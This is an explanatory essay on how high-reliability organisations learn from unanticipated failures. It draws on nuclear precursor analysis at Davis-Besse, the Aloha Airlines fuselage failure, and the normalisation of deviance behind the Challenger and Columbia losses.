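# Learning from unanticipated failures in high-reliability organisations

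## High-reliability organisations and failures nobody foresaw

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous, complex technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than its hazards would suggest. The usual examples are air traffic control, nuclear power stations and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Even these organisations sometimes suffer an unanticipated failure, meaning one whose mechanism or combination of causes appeared nowhere in their earlier analyses, procedures or training. Learning from such a failure is difficult because nobody could have put it on a checklist beforehand, and the organisation must draw the lesson without waiting for it to happen several times.

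### Where the idea came from

The term "high-reliability organisation" comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began work in the mid-1980s. The psychologist Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they had noticed a growing number of catastrophes, including the 1981 collapse of a Hyatt Regency hotel walkway and the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant. The way people had organised the work seemed to be at least part of the cause of each. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just proposed that accidents are a normal product of complex, tightly coupled systems. The Berkeley researchers looked for organisations that were highly prone to failure but had not failed. They chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class carriers, the Federal Aviation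 Administration's air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station owned by the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric.

The researchers worked mostly by watching. Roberts explains that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little use because there was no earlier literature to draw questions from. The crews could not always help either, since, as Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) remark in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, they already knew much of what the researchers reported about carriers but seldom put it into words.

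Most organisations learn by trial and error. La Porte and Paula Consolini pointed out in 1991 that a high-reliability organisation cannot safely do this, because its first error may leave it no chance to try again. The harm from one failure can outweigh anything learned from it. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, make the same point by distinguishing hazard from risk, as engineers do. Hazard is the harm that a failure would do, while risk also includes the probability of the failure. Good management lowers the probability but not the hazard, so a reactor core is just as hazardous at a well-run plant as at a badly run one. On their account, systems that are very hazardous and also fail often are rare because their failures put them out of existence.

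Researchers still disagree about what makes an organisation "high-reliability". Rochlin offered six criteria in 1993, which Roberts thinks draw a fairly clear boundary. The organisation must maintain high reliability to keep its permission to operate, and it must also deliver the capacity and service that the public expects. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little output. It avoids learning its main task by trial and error. It has to manage, in real time, events that it can describe in advance only in general terms. It draws criticism almost at once if either safety or service slips. Most of these criteria describe demands on an organisation rather than whether it has met them, which is probably why some researchers prefer to speak of "reliability-seeking" organisations.

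Healthcare is the obvious example of a field that seeks high reliability but has not yet attained it. Rangaraj Ramanujam, who studies medical error at Vanderbilt University, told Luce (2019), in *The Opposite of Complacent*, that healthcare as a whole does not count as highly reliable, though some parts come closer, anaesthesia most of all. He says that "reliability is highly local" and advises families worried about a complicated operation to worry more about the simple things afterwards, such as whether the patient gets the right drug and whether staff wash their hands.

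The early research is limited as evidence about how organisations learn. Roberts concedes that most studies in the field begin by picking organisations that the researchers already think reliable, so they cannot show by comparison which practices made the difference. The original three cases were also parts of larger organisations (flight operations are only one of the things a carrier does), and the team studied how these parts worked at the time, knowing little of their past. In the mid-1930s, American air traffic controllers followed aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and ground staff had no direct radio link to the pilots. The Berkeley group arrived after half a century of improvement, so their work is better evidence of what reliable operations look like than of how they became reliable.

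### Five principles

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew the case studies together in *Organizing for High Reliability*. According to The Field Guide's summary of the paper, they moved the emphasis from structure to attention. They argued that effective HROs share "collective mindfulness", meaning that people notice fine detail and can act on what they notice, and that five habits produce this mindfulness.

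Preoccupation with failure comes first. People treat any lapse as a clue to the health of the whole system, and a long run of success as a danger because it breeds complacency. In *Sense and Reliability*, a 2003 interview with Coutu, Weick gave the example of a nuclear control room. The operators almost never see a complete failure, but they make a point of noting when an automatic system does not respond as expected or the plant data look odd.

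The authors called the next habit reluctance to simplify interpretations. Weick told Coutu that workers who have to shut down the air supply system at a nuclear plant do not rely on the blueprints. They check the system itself for valves, pipes and reroutes that somebody may have added since the drawings were made, because the serious surprises are likely to come from what the drawings leave out.

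Sensitivity to operations means keeping a current, shared picture of what is happening where the work gets done. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a digest of Weick and Sutcliffe's later book, hospital wards often do this by organising everything around the caregiver at the bedside. Aircraft carriers need more equipment for it, and at the time of the Berkeley studies they used twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones, so that urgent information reached the crew in time when operations sped up.

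Attention cannot catch everything, so HROs also cultivate resilience, the capacity to keep control and recover when events fall outside their plans. Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, describe a large teaching hospital that lost its computers and with them the record numbers that identify patients. Staff instead used the pre-printed armbands that the hospital kept for mass casualties. Finance staff had nothing to do because they could not produce bills, so they carried orders and test results around the building.

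The last habit first appeared in 1999 as "underspecification of structures", which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. La Porte and Consolini had already observed authority shifting this way on carrier decks as the tempo rose. Roberts told Luce about a landing she watched early in her research. An 18-year-old deckhand, the lowest-ranking man there, had found a tool on the deck and waved off an incoming jet. The officer in charge of the tower summoned him by loudspeaker. Roberts expected him to be thrown out of the Navy, but the officer congratulated him and rewarded his crewmates as well. This is only one anecdote, though Roberts says she saw similar things repeatedly.

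### Near misses, precursors and weak signals

The incident with the deckhand's tool was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. If an engine had sucked the tool in, the aircraft might have crashed.

A precursor is an earlier, milder event that shares part of the causal path of a later accident. The best-known nuclear example took place at the Davis-Besse plant on 24 September 1977. The plant lost feedwater to a steam generator, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and stayed open, letting coolant escape. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor there, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as the accident at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later.

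A weak signal is an ambiguous sign of trouble whose meaning becomes clear only after more evidence arrives. Weick's example is Ford's recall office in the 1970s, where staff knew that the Pinto sometimes caught fire when hit from behind at low speed. They saw no need for a recall because they could not find a "traceable cause". The cause was bolts on the rear axle that punctured the petrol tank. Weick, however, tells the story already knowing this. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, makes weak signals look stronger afterwards, and it is hard to say how many equally odd reports in the same office led nowhere.

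### Three kinds of failure, two kinds of surprise

Failures differ in what the organisation knew beforehand. It foresaw some and accepted them, usually because they seemed too unlikely to justify the expense of prevention. It could have foreseen others, but nobody put the available information together or took it seriously. A third kind lay outside the organisation's understanding of its own system, so nobody would have known what to look for. An organisation can address the first kind by correcting its estimates and the second by improving how it collects and reads reports, but neither remedy does much about the third.

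The Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir introduced terms for this last problem after reflecting on the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when a combined Egyptian and Syrian attack caught Israel unprepared. A situational surprise is a rare or badly timed event that fits people's existing understanding, while a fundamental surprise shows that understanding to be wrong. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Resilience Corner* illustrates the difference with a lottery, where winning with a ticket is a situational surprise and winning without having bought one is a fundamental surprise.

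Wears and Webb set out Lanir's four tests:

- A situational surprise is compatible with what people believed about how things work. A fundamental surprise refutes it.
- Before a fundamental surprise, nobody can define the issues on which to stay alert.
- Advance information can avert a situational surprise. In the fundamental case the information is itself the surprise (anyone who hears that they are about to win a lottery they never entered is astonished already).
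- Learning from a situational surprise seems easy, and learning from a fundamental one is difficult.

The hospital that Wears and Webb studied shows that the tests are less clear-cut in practice than on paper. Shortly before midnight on a Monday, a hardware fault in a network component brought down almost all of the hospital's computing for 67 hours. The hospital cancelled 52 major procedures and many minor ones, diverted at least 70 ambulance cases and bore direct costs of nearly $4 million, although as far as anyone knows no patient came to harm. Technicians replaced the faulty part, but the system would not restart. It was blocked by software modules left over from a "high availability computing" project that had been half-abandoned some years earlier, and nobody had known they were there. A second, unrelated hardware fault caused further delay. After that was repaired, the staff discovered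 that the same project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so no one in the IT department could correct them.

The event can be read as a situational surprise, since parts do break and the hospital had suffered a total computer failure 13 years before. On that reading it called for better preparation, and the hospital's review collected 104 items to improve. But the event also showed that the IT department had been wrong to believe that it understood its own systems and that only sabotage could compromise the highest level of access. Nobody knew what else a succession of vendors and consultants had left behind. Wears and Webb hold that both readings are valid and that a full understanding needs both.

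How people understood the failure depended on their role and when they asked about it. The full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge, and by then people had come to believe that a part had broken. IT leaders understood what the permissions meant and explained it candidly. Senior managers without a technical background found this much harder to follow than a failed component, and with a new records system due in nine months, they had little reason to study the old one. Clinical staff may not have needed the deeper lesson at all, since doctors and nurses have to cope with computer failures but have little part in preventing them.

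In other cases, too, the classification depends on the observer. A National Academies panel on human factors in nuclear safety classed Three Mile Island as a fundamental surprise. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a paper on how engineers estimate the probabilities of accidents, uses it to illustrate a milder kind of surprise, a startling combination of seemingly unrelated events, practices and influences. The crew at Davis-Besse would have found the accident's opening minutes familiar. Even the war that inspired Lanir's distinction has been classed both ways, since Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, calls it a situational surprise for Israeli intelligence. The classification can also change over time. In *Error as Information*, Woods, Dekker and colleagues describe an overseas fire that people noticed but thought irrelevant until they had a fire of their own,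 which made the earlier one critically important.

Whether a surprise is situational or fundamental therefore depends on how the event relates to what somebody believed at the time, which leaves room for argument after every accident. A broken component is easier to explain and fix than a mistaken belief, and Wears and Webb observe a strong tendency to reinterpret fundamental surprises as situational ones.

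Some failures may also be impossible to catch, however alert an organisation is. *Fundamental on Situational Surprise*, the book version of the hospital study, points out that some surprises have no precursor and no gradual drift that might have given even a soft signal. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) argues from the 1988 fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines flight that some accidents are unavoidable. If so, an organisation can only respond well to some failures and learn from them afterwards.

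### The two reminders at Diablo Canyon

*Organizing for Reliable Work* reports that people in the Diablo Canyon control rooms and workshops remind themselves that "we have not yet experienced all potential failure modes that could occur here", and that they have not yet "deduced" them all either.

The first reminder is that a plant's clean record covers only what has happened so far. The second is that its engineers' analysis may also be incomplete, which is less comfortable because people who distrust the plant's luck can still trust the engineers to have worked out the rest. Neither reminder specifies what to look for, but both can change how people treat an odd reading, which might be the first sign of something that is in neither the records nor the calculations. This is awareness of vulnerability, the shared and maintained belief that the organisation can still fail badly in ways it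 has not yet identified.

La Porte and Thomas looked at refuelling, when workers open the reactor and the danger of exposure to radiation rises. Any member of the radiation protection staff who saw a dangerous practice could stop the work, and was supposed to, even though each reactor brought in about $100,000 an hour in full operation. One senior manager in that unit said that government inspectors, in his view, arrived expecting a cover-up, so he gave them a list of his four or five most serious problems and invited them to check whether his solutions were working. This is the manager's own account, from one plant that the researchers chose partly because it ran well, and they are careful not to generalise from it to the rest of the industry. His behaviour is still surprising for a regulated firm, but the reminders help explain it, since a manager who assumes there are faults he has not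 found can use the inspectors' help in finding them.

Learning from an unanticipated failure is a cycle that can break at several points. People have to expect that something unknown can go wrong, or they will explain away the first sign of it. Someone has to notice the sign and report it, which takes the confidence of the deckhand or the candour of the manager with his list. Investigators have to find the mistaken belief behind the broken part, and the organisation has to change something as a result. The lesson then has to spread to people who were not there. The cycle stopped at this point at the hospital. The IT department tightened its rules on undocumented changes by vendors and resolved to expect further surprises, but hardly anyone outside the department learned why. Finally, people have to remember the reason along with the rule. Roberts tells a story, apocryphal by her own account,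 about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Every time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. No one knew why until a veteran of the previous war saw the drill and explained that the man was holding the horses.

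## Learning from few events without knowing the lesson in advance

An organisation has to decide what to record, whom to train and what to pay for before it knows what it will need to learn. It could take thousands of different measurements, and the one that would have revealed the danger looks obvious only after an accident. A long run of success helps less than people tend to expect.

### What a clean record can prove

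Suppose that each flight of a spacecraft has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in disaster, and that the flights do not affect one another. The probability of *n* flights in a row without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high value of *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the run counts as evidence against it. By convention, statisticians exclude any value of *p* that would have given such a run less than one chance in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

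*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The answer comes out close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger took off in January 1986. For 24 flights the formula gives 11.7%, and the shortcut gives 12.5%. Someone who looked only at the flight record could not have ruled out a failure rate of one flight in nine. The true rate was probably much lower, since the Shuttle lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1.5%, but 24 flights were too few to show this. To support a claim of one loss in 100,000 flights, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

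Airlines face the same difficulty, even though they have far more flights to count. If a change in airline practice raised the risk of a crash from one in three million flights to one in two million, the expected number of crashes over six million flights would rise from two to three, and nobody could tell that difference from luck.

Even the 12% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. Challenger launched in colder weather than any Shuttle before it, so the earlier flights could not rule out any failure rate at that temperature. Wear also undermines the assumption, since metal that has survived 80,000 flights may be more likely to crack on the next flight than it was on the first.

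Schulman (2021), a political scientist who has studied how control rooms manage risk, reports that nuclear operators may shut down a reactor because they are "operating outside of analysis", even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. They treat the lack of relevant experience as a danger in itself.

### Samples of one or fewer

If counting outcomes teaches little, an organisation has to learn more from each event. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. People can experience the event more richly, or they can simulate experience they never had.

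A single accident contains hundreds of decisions, readings and conversations that investigators can examine separately. They can also ask several people to interpret it, since a pilot and a mechanic will notice different things. The hospital that lost its computers drew its long list of improvements from one event in this way. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends treating rare events as detailed stories for this reason. It also says that commercial aviation's success is in some ways a disadvantage, because "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely".

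Simulated experience includes near histories, the events that almost happened. On this view, what did happen is one draw from a larger set of things that could have happened, and a near collision gives some information about the rest. A near collision between two aircraft is evidence of danger, because they came close enough to hit each other, but also evidence that the defences work, because someone or something kept them apart. March and his co-authors saw no general rule for deciding which of these opposite lessons an organisation should learn.

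Michal Tamuz, one of those co-authors, later wrote in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) that engineers in nuclear power and chemicals have long assumed that only chance separates a near accident from a real one. If so, organisations can learn about accidents from near accidents, without suffering the harm. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, accept this assumption for moderately safe activities such as chemical manufacturing and charter flights, where the same factors appear in incidents and accidents. They expect less from studying near accidents in the safest transport systems, whose rare accidents tend to arise from combinations of factors in ordinary work rather than from the failure of a single part. Near accidents may therefore become less informative as an industry gets safer and has fewer accidents to study.

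Hypothetical histories, such as war games and scenario exercises, cover events that have not even nearly happened. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes a computerised version for road safety, in which researchers use sparse crash records to generate many simulated crashes, then test vehicles, roads and policies against them before deployment. The proposal includes checking that the simulated traffic stays statistically realistic. However, this check can only compare the simulation with observed traffic, so it offers little assurance about a kind of crash that has never occurred.

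Anyone using these methods risks reading too much into one story. March and his colleagues distinguish reliability, meaning that people share an interpretation, from validity, meaning that the interpretation is right. A vivid accident can easily leave people sharing an interpretation that is wrong. Organisations also tend to dwell on an event because it came at a turning point or makes a good metaphor, though neither reason makes it typical.

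Tamuz points out that in a single complicated accident it can be hard to tell a precursor from a coincidence. An investigator who examines 200 features of the day, each of which is unusual one day in fifty, should expect four of them to look odd even if none had anything to do with the accident. The investigator can check whether the same oddities were present on days when nothing went wrong, but only if someone decided to keep records of those days.

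### Putting a number on a near-disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to judge how close events at nuclear power stations had come to causing an accident. The programme was a response to a review of risk assessment from the previous year. Its staff read event and inspection reports and estimate how likely each event was to have led to reactor core damage if other things had also failed.

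Analysts use a risk model of the nuclear plant built from event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works. A fault tree shows which failures of pumps, valves and people could cause a system to fail. The analysts mark whatever failed in the event as failed, normally leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, or P(core damage | event).

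Sometimes nothing sets off an accident and the plant merely runs for a while with a hidden defect. In that case the analysts subtract the risk that the plant would have carried anyway over the same period:

increase in risk = P(core damage | defect) − P(core damage | no defect)

Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that an event counts as a precursor if either figure is at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). It counts as a "significant" precursor if either figure is at least 10⁻³ (one in a thousand).

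One example is Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a stuck valve in 1977 foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, the operator, FirstEnergy, then found cracks in three of the nozzles through which the control rods enter the reactor vessel. One nozzle came loose during the repairs. Coolant containing boric acid had been leaking, probably for six to eight years, and had corroded a cavity through the steel of the vessel's head. Only the stainless steel lining held in the pressure over an area about the size of two playing cards. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, gives the lining's thickness as 3/16 inch (about 5 millimetres).

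The company found two more defects that autumn. Debris and unsuitable coatings could have clogged the emergency sump, the pit from which pumps return spilled coolant to the core. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three defects had existed at the same time for at least a year, although no accident had tested the affected equipment.

In the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the analysts worked out the risk for the year before the discovery. They put the chance that the weakened head would give way and cause a large loss of coolant at about 0.026 for the year, compared with about five in a million normally. If it did, the sump would fail with a probability of 0.2, and the operators would fail to recover it with a probability of 0.8. Multiplying the three gives the main path to core damage:

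0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0042

This path accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase in risk at Davis-Besse. The total was 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The analysts also calculated narrower cases, leaving out one defect after another. Their best estimates show how much the answer depends on what an analyst knows to include.

| Defects included | Period | Increase in the probability of core damage |
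|---|---|---|
| Cracked nozzles only | Six weeks | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cracked nozzles only | One year | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cracked nozzles and corroded head | One year | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nozzles, head, sump and pumps | One year | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The NRC analysts describe the six-week case as comparable to the decision to let the plant operate. The agency's staff had already worried about cracked nozzles, but NIRS recounts that the agency shelved an order against the plant and let it run until the February shutdown. The nozzles alone added only a small risk over a few more weeks of operation. The full figure for the year is a thousand times larger. The longer period accounts for a factor of about nine, and defects that nobody had yet found account for the remaining factor of more than a hundred.

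The analysts also had to change the model. Its standard probability for a sump failure was 5 × 10⁻⁵, taken from a 1989 study of another plant. An influential 1975 study had used one in a million, with no significant explanation. For a large loss of coolant at Davis-Besse, the analysts raised the probability of sump failure to 0.2, 4,000 times the standard value. They also added new branches to the fault trees and used expert judgement and a metallurgical model to estimate how the cavity might have grown.

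A risk model cannot estimate the risk from an accident path it does not contain. Schulman distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs from uncertainty about its structure and from incompleteness, where people have left something out. The Davis-Besse analysts could address much of the input uncertainty by trying different values, and every version of the combined case stayed above one in a thousand. Varying the inputs would not have revealed the cavity beforehand. Precursor analysis is still useful for learning because the NRC feeds the findings back into its plant models. Analysts can then include a path they previously had no reason to consider, but only after it has appeared at a plant.

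### Reasonable beliefs that were false

The sociologist John Downer thinks engineers can never remove this limit entirely. They cannot observe directly that a design is safe, so they infer it from calculations and tests. Every test differs from real use in some respects, and someone has to judge which differences matter. That judgement relies on beliefs about the technology, and testing those beliefs requires more such judgements. Some of the beliefs will turn out to be false even though competent people had good reasons to hold them. Downer calls an accident caused by such a belief an epistemic accident.

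His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was cruising at 24,000 feet above Hawaii when a large section of the cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made nearly 90,000 flights, most of them short and through salty air.

Boeing's engineers had expected a growing crack in the fuselage to let the air out without destroying the structure. Metal straps divided the skin into small panels, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and open a flap. They had tested this by driving blades into a pressurised section of fuselage. But they had not allowed for a row of tiny cracks at neighbouring rivet holes, which could join up and run straight past the straps as the glue in the joints failed and the metal corroded. The test fuselage had not spent two decades in sea air, and the engineers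 had not seen why that would matter so much.

Downer contrasts this with Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small faults combine by bad luck in a complicated system. Such a combination may never recur, so the organisation learns little from it. A false belief, however, can cause even a fairly simple structure to fail, and can cause further failures wherever engineers have relied on the same belief. People learn more from this kind of accident because they can correct the belief throughout the fleet.

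There had been warnings about this aircraft, although Downer's argument implies that no amount of diligence would have caught the error. Boeing had known since the early 1970s that the glued joints on its early 737s could separate and corrode, and it had told airlines to inspect them. In 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made inspections compulsory for some of the joints that Boeing had listed, but not for the one that failed. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding the flight but told no one. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage, and also criticised the FAA.

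These warnings count against the claim that nothing could have prevented this accident. A mechanic who found the cracks could have grounded the aircraft without knowing that Boeing's theory of gentle failure was wrong. Downer's reasonable reply is that the false theory made the warnings seem less urgent, because someone who expects a crack to open a harmless flap sees less need to find it early. The accident was preventable, but the error in the theory was much harder to discover, and an organisation that replaced the cracked joint would still have believed the theory.

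Schulman rejects the more general argument, which he quotes from Downer, that some failures are "inherently unpredictable and therefore unavoidable". He replies that deep uncertainty is very seldom central to major infrastructure accidents. In accidents from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to Deepwater Horizon, he finds errors involving things that people could have known, or that somebody knew but failed to pass on. He thinks managers should worry more about these "unknown knowns" than about unknown unknowns.

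Schulman's examples are a useful argument against fatalism, but they prove less than he suggests. Investigators search hard for missed warnings after a famous disaster, and in a large organisation they will nearly always find some. The phrase "could have been known" is also very broad, since almost any physical fact could have been known to someone who ran the right test. And as with the reports at Ford's recall office, it is hard to know how many equally strong warnings were not followed by an accident. The share of accidents that no one could have foreseen therefore remains uncertain, though he is probably right that it is small.

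### Anticipation, resilience and records without a question

The disagreement affects how organisations spend money, because what they spend on foreseeing accidents is not available for coping with them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning from the experience. A flood wall is useful only against floods, whereas spare money, equipment and skilled people can help in many kinds of emergency. Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. Elsewhere he distrusted it, because many predicted dangers never arrive and the precautions can create new ones.

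This kind of resilience depends on errors being small enough to survive. High-reliability organisations cannot count on that, so they do not rely on it alone. Dekker and colleagues report that these organisations rotate people through different jobs so that more than one person has each skill. Some also keep old equipment in use beside the new. Researchers found that this mixture let operations continue during a power failure, whatever its cause.

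Rotation partly solves the problem of deciding whom to train. Because several people can do the work, the organisation does not need to guess which specialist will be missing when a failure occurs. Rotation requires extra training and staff time, which may look wasteful in an ordinary year, so it is vulnerable to budget cuts.

A flight recorder stores measurements during every flight, and nearly all of them are of no interest to anyone. The early American recorders captured only five things: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. American rules now require 88 kinds of data on newer airliners. Because investigators can examine the data after a crash, nobody has to know in advance which measurement will explain it.

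The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a confidential American programme that collects incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Tamuz writes that after a crash, its analysts search the database for near accidents under similar conditions. A report that seemed isolated when the pilot sent it in can then become part of a pattern. She also notes that pooling reports nationally reveals patterns in events so rare that a single airline might dismiss each as a freak occurrence.

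However, every record is shaped partly by the questions people expected to ask, because someone chose the sensors, the boxes on the form and how long to keep the data. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and investigators lost the cockpit conversation because the voice recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody stopped it in time. Longer recordings would have helped them, but the choice of how long to keep recordings involves privacy as well as storage, and crews have reasons to object to having every remark on file.

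Fear of punishment can also make people less willing to report what happened. Tamuz warns that organisations give people a reason to keep quiet when they use the same data for discipline and for learning. The American reporting system removes the names of pilots and airlines for this reason. But without those names, decision-makers cannot use the reports to find and correct a hazard at a particular airline.

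A larger archive also contains more coincidences. If analysts monitor 1,000 measurements, and each strays outside its normal range on one day in a hundred, about ten will look abnormal on any ordinary day. Searching only the records from the day of an accident is therefore misleading, and broad records are most useful when analysts can compare that day with many uneventful ones.

Finally, someone has to read the records and have the authority to act on them. Analysts at the reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even while following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, this information did not reach the right people at the FAA, and nobody took corrective action until such turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

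## Keeping an organisation aware that it can fail

Records and reports are of little use to people who are already sure that their system is safe. The staff at Diablo Canyon used their two reminders to stay aware that they were vulnerable. In everyday work, this awareness affects whether people pay attention to an odd event, how much evidence they want before they stop work, and what they conclude when nothing goes wrong.

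### How the belief affects decisions

People judge whether an event is odd by comparing it with what they expected. Engineers who believe the analysis of a rocket joint is complete will look for a harmless reason why a seal is scorched, and will often find one. They are more likely to suspect that the scorching comes from something the analysis missed if they expect the analysis to have gaps.

The same belief affects the decision to stop. Suppose that a delay costs *C*, that a disaster costs *L*, and that going ahead will end in disaster with probability *p*. If the delay would prevent the disaster, it is worth its cost on average whenever

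*p* > *C*/*L*

When a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as a delay, people should stop if the probability of disaster is above one in a thousand. Nobody can prove a risk that small from a handful of events, so an organisation that waits for proof will go ahead far too often.

People also tend to find safe outcomes more reassuring than they should. Suppose engineers think a recurring fault is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 5% chance of destroying the vehicle each time it occurs. The vehicle then survives the fault six times. It would have about a 74% chance of doing so even if the fault were dangerous, so its survival is only weak evidence that the fault is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fault is dangerous falls from 50% to about 42%, and the chance of losing the vehicle at the next occurrence is still about 2%.

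### O-rings and the moving baseline

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that gas was eroding the rings, and had come to accept it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a warning sign as acceptable because nothing bad has followed it so far.

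The same steps were repeated each time. Engineers saw a sign of possible danger, and NASA formally acknowledged it. Reviewers examined the evidence and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, officials accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew. When more damage appeared, the reviewers compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design, which allowed for no erosion. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares Challenger with the later loss of Columbia, the first acceptance was the turning point, after which further erosion looked like proof that the joint was behaving as predicted. The board compared the engineers' experience base to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to take in larger and larger deviations.

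A Shuttle flight in January 1985 nearly broke the cycle. It launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the main O-ring and reached the backup. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But the backup ring was undamaged, the erosion of the main ring was within past experience, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the work had low priority. A year later they still had no test data on cold and erosion. NASA had meanwhile reclassified the joint from a critical part to one with a backup, and it closed the problem in its tracking system the month before Challenger's last flight.

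Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why such evidence did not alarm people at the time. Some of it was mixed, because flights with little or no damage would follow one with a damaged joint, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. The cold launch of 1985 was a weak signal because its circumstances seemed so unusual. Eventually erosion happened so often that it came to seem routine. Vaughan also argues that everyone at NASA knew about the problem, so nobody had hidden it from senior managers. The people responsible for oversight relied on the project's own engineers for analysis and so tended to confirm it, which she calls structural secrecy.

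On this account, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. In *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, Vaughan told the magazine Astronomy that the accident surprised them as much as anyone because they had thought it was safe to fly. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated Challenger, had compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal.

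Redefining a deviation as acceptable can be reasonable. Some requirements are stricter than they need to be, and the Shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so NASA could not have treated each one as an emergency. It did ground the fleet, sometimes for months, over faults with an obvious link to disaster, such as bad wiring. The board observed that engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings but never why. An organisation that has found and tested the cause of a deviation has grounds for setting a new limit, but NASA relied mainly on the fact that the Shuttle had returned from earlier flights.

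### Foam follows the same course

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The original specification said the tank should shed no debris, and the designers built the heat shield assuming that only tiny pieces would strike it. On the Shuttle's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles.

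The foam that destroyed Columbia came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the tank was attached to the orbiter. The first known foam loss from this spot was in 1983. NASA closed the case after repairing the tiles, with nothing in the paperwork about preventing further foam loss. After a loss in 1992, two NASA offices reached different conclusions. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", and the other said the foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue". By 1993 managers were describing foam debris as "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced this label after Challenger to direct attention to more serious problems, and as a result foam got less attention.

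Good pictures of the ramp existed for 72 flights, and on seven of those flights (about 10%) they showed foam missing. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked it to search its images again. The last loss before Columbia's final flight was in October 2002, when a piece about 12 inches long gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photographic analysts recommended recording the loss as an in-flight anomaly, a category that would have required managers to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned someone to find the cause, and the deadline for that work slipped until after Columbia's flight.

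Their written case for continuing to fly contained little engineering. They claimed that the ramp's design had not changed, which was untrue, and that foam was no more or less likely to come off than before. The board pointed out that this only meant the next flight was as likely to lose foam as earlier ones. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but its calculation left out three known losses and did not allow for the flights without usable pictures.

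NASA had once taken debris much more seriously. In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, booster debris struck Atlantis, and mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. The debris had knocked off a tile that happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. The commander later told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. Fourteen years later, managers refused to request pictures of Columbia in orbit.

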